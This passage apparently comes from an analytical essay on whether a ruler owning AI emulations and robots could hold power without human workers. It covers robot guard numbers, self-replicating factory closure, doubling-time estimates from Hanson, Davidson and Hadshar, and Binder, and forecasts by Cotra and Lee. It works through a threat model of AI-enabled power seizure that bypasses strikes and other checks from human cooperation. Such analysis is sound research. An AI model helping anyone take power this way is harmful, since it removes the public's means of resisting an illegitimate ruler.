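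But the robots would still need electricity, networks and chips from the supply base. A small force could have its own generators and computers, and might outlast a long strike by civilian workers. Fighting an army would be much harder. Ukraine needs millions of drones a year because most attack drones fly only once. An owner at war would likewise depend on drone factories and foreign parts suppliers.

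Staying in power this way would not keep the rest of the country running. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana took power in a coup but later handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. He thinks powerful enough AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. Until machine bodies can do those people's physical work, armed robots could keep strikers out of a power station but couldn't repair its turbines.

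The ruler could try to force people to do the repairs, but guards add to the number of bodies required. In the earlier illustration, a highly automated supply base still needed 420,000 workers, spread over 100,000 sites. One robot guard on duty at every site, with 80 percent availability, would take

100,000 / 0.8 = 125,000 robots

or more than five times as many as the whole police force. Housing the workers together would save guards, but somebody would still have to escort them to the power lines and pumps. Even then the workers might walk out again, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978.

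A ruler with money would usually spend less by paying workers than by using guards to force them to work, as the Gulf monarchies have found. The 125,000 robot guards would also need about 340 to 12,500 technicians, depending on how often the robots broke down, and the ruler could hardly trust unwilling workers to repair them.

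## How quickly enough robots could be built

A ruler who can't trust unwilling workers to repair the robots needs robots that can repair and build each other. If robots could also build the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, replacing a human worker would take as long as making a machine, and the ruler would be self-sufficient. Several writers have estimated how fast such robots could multiply once they were good enough, but forecasts of when they will be good enough differ by decades.

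### A loop that runs through many factories

A robot that assembles another robot from a box of parts still depends on whoever made the parts. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a whole set of factories to reproduce together, rather than single robots copying themselves. An elbow motor, for example, contains copper wire, magnets and bearings. The magnets need rare-earth metals from a mine, and the bearings need hard steel and a grinding machine. The grinding machine also contains motors and bearings, so the supply chain is circular. Robots would end the dependence on people only if no step in the chain needed human manual labor.

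NASA sponsored the classic study of this problem in the summer of 1980. A team of engineers designed a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon, dig up the soil and build a second factory like itself in about a year. They used the word *closure* for the share of its own needs that a factory can supply. They thought their factory could make at least nine-tenths of its own mass, but the rest, such as computer chips and precision parts, would have to keep coming from Earth.

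If a factory has mass M and closure c, copying it takes imports of

(1 − c) × M

At 95 percent closure, the first copy of a 100-ton factory would need five tons from Earth. After ten doublings there would be 102,400 tons of factories, and the next doubling would need 5,120 tons from Earth. Growth doesn't reduce this kind of dependence, because the imports grow as fast as the factories.

An owner of emulations would have the same difficulty on Earth. A robot's chips weigh very little, but they come from the most complicated part of the supply chain. A robot industry that made everything except its chips would supply almost all of its own needs by weight, but it still couldn't grow without TSMC.

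However, the loop can be smaller than today's economy. Binder points out that it needs construction, machining and assembly, but not robot doctors or babysitters. Once no people worked in it, it wouldn't need farms or schools either.

### Hanson's few weeks

Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in size every few weeks. One of his arguments starts from how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and the other extends a historical trend. Human output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

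Neither argument is strong. A steel mill may soon produce its own weight in steel, but a new mill also needs cranes, motors, heat-resistant brick and control electronics, which take far more work per ton. The trend consists of only two jumps and doesn't explain why a third should be the same size. Hanson also published a growth model in 2001 that gives a slower estimate. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), lists it among the models that agree with a doubling time of about a year.

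### Two rough calculations that give a year

Davidson and Hadshar tried two methods. One compares the equipment and buildings that manufacturers own with the value they add in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value is new factories, the stock doubles in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022 they give

doubling time = capital / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

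Their page gives the two figures in billions of dollars, but they must mean trillions, since $2.6 billion would be only about $200 for each American factory worker. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio. They then lower their estimate from two years to one or less, mainly because AI would run the factories better. They expect the gain from working day and night to outweigh the cost of the labor that the calculation leaves out.

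The calculation also leaves out mines, power plants and builders, although factories can't double without them. Power plants in particular take a lot of capital for what they produce.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and, with very good direction, gets twice as much done in each hour, so its work is worth

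$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

A robot priced at $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, which will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in a year, each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as large a share. Building the factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also cost far more. These corrections bring the estimate to one or two years, and cheap mental work in designing and planning robots brings it back to about one. The paper gives this method less weight, and its appendix concludes more loosely that robots would at first double in "a few years".

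The $240,000 figure is for a robot with a body at least as good as a person's. Remote operators using today's robot arms took about six times as long as people using their bare hands. If robots took six times as long to do all their work, the $240,000 would fall to $40,000 a year, and a $100,000 robot would have to last two and a half years to pay for itself.

A lower price would help. Davidson and Hadshar put the price of current humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder expects them to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars, since the two contain much the same materials and parts. Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked as fast as a person, or in about eight months at one-sixth of that speed.

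### Binder's calculation from industry tables

Binder also gets about a year, but from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it uses. Binder uses these to calculate how fast all the industries could grow together if robots did the work and nobody consumed anything.

An economy with only two industries shows how this works. Suppose that it has 100 identical machines, and that each can do one of two jobs for a year:

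- In the workshop, it builds two new machines, using five tons of steel for each.
- In the mill, it makes ten tons of steel.

A machine in the workshop uses ten tons of steel a year, which is what one machine in the mill produces. The economy therefore grows fastest with 50 machines in each place. The workshop then builds 100 new machines in the first year, and the economy doubles. With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the workshop, steel would pile up and the workshop would build only 40.

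If every machine needs an operator and there are only 100 people, any machines beyond the first 100 stand idle, so nobody has any reason to build them. According to Binder, this is why today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace things that wear out. But if the workshop can also build robot operators, each with a tenth of the steel and time that a machine takes, the economy can grow by 91 percent a year and double in about 13 months. Emulations alone would provide the operators' minds but not their bodies, so growth would still stop at 100 machines.

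With hundreds of industries the same reasoning becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is a list of what each industry produces in a year. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it wears out, and K the equipment it needs to have. The growth rate g is the fastest that satisfies the equation for every industry at once, and the doubling time is 0.69/g. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for 398 industries, which convert into these doubling times:

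| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories keep present hours | Factories run day and night, as in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

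The estimate of "about a year" applies to an economy that reinvests nearly everything it makes in growth. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to do this, because any that reinvested less would soon fall behind. An owner who still had to feed and pay millions of workers couldn't reinvest that much.

In the fastest-growing version of the economy, making robots takes only 1.4 percent of output, and data centers take 0.5 percent. Construction and machinery would need much larger shares, with construction growing from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. At present factory hours, the economy would double in 2.1 years instead of 1.2 even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes.

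Binder assumes that one AI server can replace more than a hundred workers. An emulation that copies a brain in biological detail could need much more computing than that. In the comments on his post, Binder says a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth severely, though he expects costs to fall.

Another commenter doubts that advanced chip production could double every year. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an expanding economy needs, and that enough spending could make up for the long time it takes to build chip factories. But he admits that he hasn't looked closely and that his tables could hide the problem by averaging chips with simpler products. This is probably the biggest gap in the calculation for an owner who wants independence, because a closed loop has to include chips, however little they add to total cost.

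### Faster methods and smaller machines

Binder's one-year estimate assumes that robots work the way Americans did in 2017. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops that assumption and estimates doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology. Factories without people don't need offices, staff canteens or cabs for drivers. When the economy doubles every year, it also makes sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

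Some of the gain comes from going back to old methods. Modern factories use a lot of labor-saving equipment. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five and far more machinery. If robot workers were cheap, the 1947 mill could be the better choice because it takes less capital to build. The owner would need more robots but would have fewer complicated machines to reproduce.

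An engineer commenting on the same post estimated about five weeks. He also started from about a year for a workshop to copy itself, but then made everything five times smaller, because most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. He mentions some exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. The tiny factories would multiply first and build full-sized ones later. This might make Hanson's estimate of weeks possible, but nobody has built such an economy of miniature machines.

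Technology might also improve as the robots multiplied. Davidson and Hadshar guess, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. They think doubling times might eventually shrink to days or weeks, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise gives a doubling time of a few years, or even months, at current rates of building factories and robots, possibly falling to days or weeks when growth peaks. Insects show that reproduction this fast is physically possible, but robots, unlike flies, would need chip factories to multiply.

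The estimates differ mainly because they assume different equipment. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's equipment with better minds in control, as does the main version of Binder's calculation. The shorter estimates assume both better minds and redesigned equipment.

### Building up from today's economy

The doubling times in Binder's table apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Compared with that mix, today's economy makes too many houses and consumer goods and too little metal and machinery. The machine tools needed to make robots are also in short supply.

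The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model. Investors divert a share s of a country's yearly output Y to a new sector that robots run, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at rate g, its stock of capital after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If v is the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, the country's output has doubled when K reaches vY, which happens at

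t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the share s, so even large changes in s have a modest effect. Diverting 13 percent of output, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, doubles the economy in about five years, while diverting 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve. For the United States, 0.1 percent is around $30 billion a year, which one very large company could afford. A small group might therefore be able to start such a sector without controlling a country, provided others kept selling it machines and materials until it could make its own.

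A more realistic model follows 71 industries. Metal and machinery output doubles within months because so little is produced today. Electricity output grows slowest because the country already produces a lot and new power plants need a great deal of capital. With plausible saving rates and construction times, it takes four or five years to double, even with factories running day and night. The next doubling takes about half as long. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most.

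The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories work day and night. As a check, Binder cites Epoch AI, a research group that thought 5 to 15 million humanoids a year was plausible by 2030 if demand surged.

But these models start in the year when methods are mature and machines can do all the work, including odd jobs, rather than in 2026.

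### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

If a stock of robots grows from N₀ to N, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(N/N₀)

About 50,000 humanoid robots probably exist today, judging by recent shipments. Factories use about 4.7 million industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to the floor. The table uses a target of 100 million robots because Lee mentions that number as the low end of what replacing people might require. The last column uses Davidson and Hadshar's figure for how long the number of robots in the world most recently took to double.

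| Starting stock | Doublings | One year each | Two years each | Six years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 humanoids | 11 | 11 years | 22 years | 66 years |
| 4.7 million industrial robots | 4.4 | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 26 years |

The starting point matters as much as the speed. The upper row is more relevant because a welding arm can't climb into a crawl space. But an owner who could redesign the work to suit fixed arms and wheeled machines would start closer to the lower row.

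The number of humanoids might also grow faster at first than in either row, because human workers can build them in existing factories. Shipments almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026 without any robots reproducing themselves. The one-year and two-year estimates become relevant later, when building more robots requires more mines and power plants than the old economy can spare.

Learning would also speed up robot production. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, eleven doublings would take five and a half years.

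None of these calculations accounts for robots wearing out. If each robot lasted only one year, doubling the stock every year would mean building twice as many robots as if none wore out, because the whole existing stock would also have to be replaced.

### More workers before fewer

Early in the build-up, demand for human workers would probably rise as investors competed for builders and factories hired more staff. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, so even idle factories would start up again.

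The number of workers needed depends on how much the economy makes and on the share of the work that people still do. Suppose that output doubles in the first four years while machines take over 40 percent of the work. The economy then needs

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

times as many workers as at the start. If output doubles again over the next two years and people's share falls to 10 percent, it needs 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times as many. Binder's model gives roughly that growth in electricity, but the shares are invented. When output doubles every year, the number of workers falls only if their share of the work more than halves every year.

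The extra demand would be for particular trades. Construction would have to quadruple its share of output, and it is one of the areas where robots do least. Emulated experts could direct novices through earpieces, and the estimated gain of up to tenfold might cover much of the shortage, but the novices would still have to come to work. A strike by builders and electricians in the third year would stop work on the robot factories meant to make their replacements, and they would know it was probably one of their last chances to strike.

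An owner might prefer to grow slowly, because automating the existing supply base without enlarging it would reduce the number of human workers needed from the start. But a rival who accepted several years of greater dependence on human workers could end up with a much bigger economy. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

### When robots will be good enough

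Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder shows fast growth to be possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. Cotra and Lee do put probabilities on when AI systems could reach self-sufficiency:

- Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, and possibly much sooner.
- Lee puts it at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

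Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and computer work at the same time, while AI becomes intelligent enough to learn even the unwritten parts of chip-making. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots, because systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research and produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. She and Lee disagree about how quickly even a very intelligent system could invent something so new.

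Lee bases his forecast mostly on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which took years longer to spread than he expected. He thinks the first humanoid robot with human abilities would likely be a machine that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He also suspects that steel and plastic may never do some things that living tissue does, such as heal a cut. Airplanes outdo birds in many ways, he says, but engineers are nowhere near building one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. If human hands are similarly hard to copy, robots might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

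Cotra asked Lee whether they should expect production to keep doubling if everybody agreed that robot bodies were good enough and makers had built 1,000 in one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. Lee accepted that production and cost become very predictable once that kind of growth has started, but he found it much harder to predict when robots would stop needing constant repairs.

The forecasters disagree less about how quickly robots could be scaled up than their overall forecasts suggest. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. Eleven doublings in that time would mean one every 11 to 22 months, close to the estimates by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder. Most of the fifty years in Lee's forecast therefore seem to be for developing the prototype.

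If we assume that emulation works, Cotra's forecast would shorten more than Lee's, because she thinks robots mainly lack good minds. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years but still lacked the bodies.

Both forecasts also start from the present, whereas human emulation is probably still a few decades away. AI-controlled robots could be running the whole supply base before anyone copies a human mind if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right, the owner of the first emulations could still need human workers for decades.
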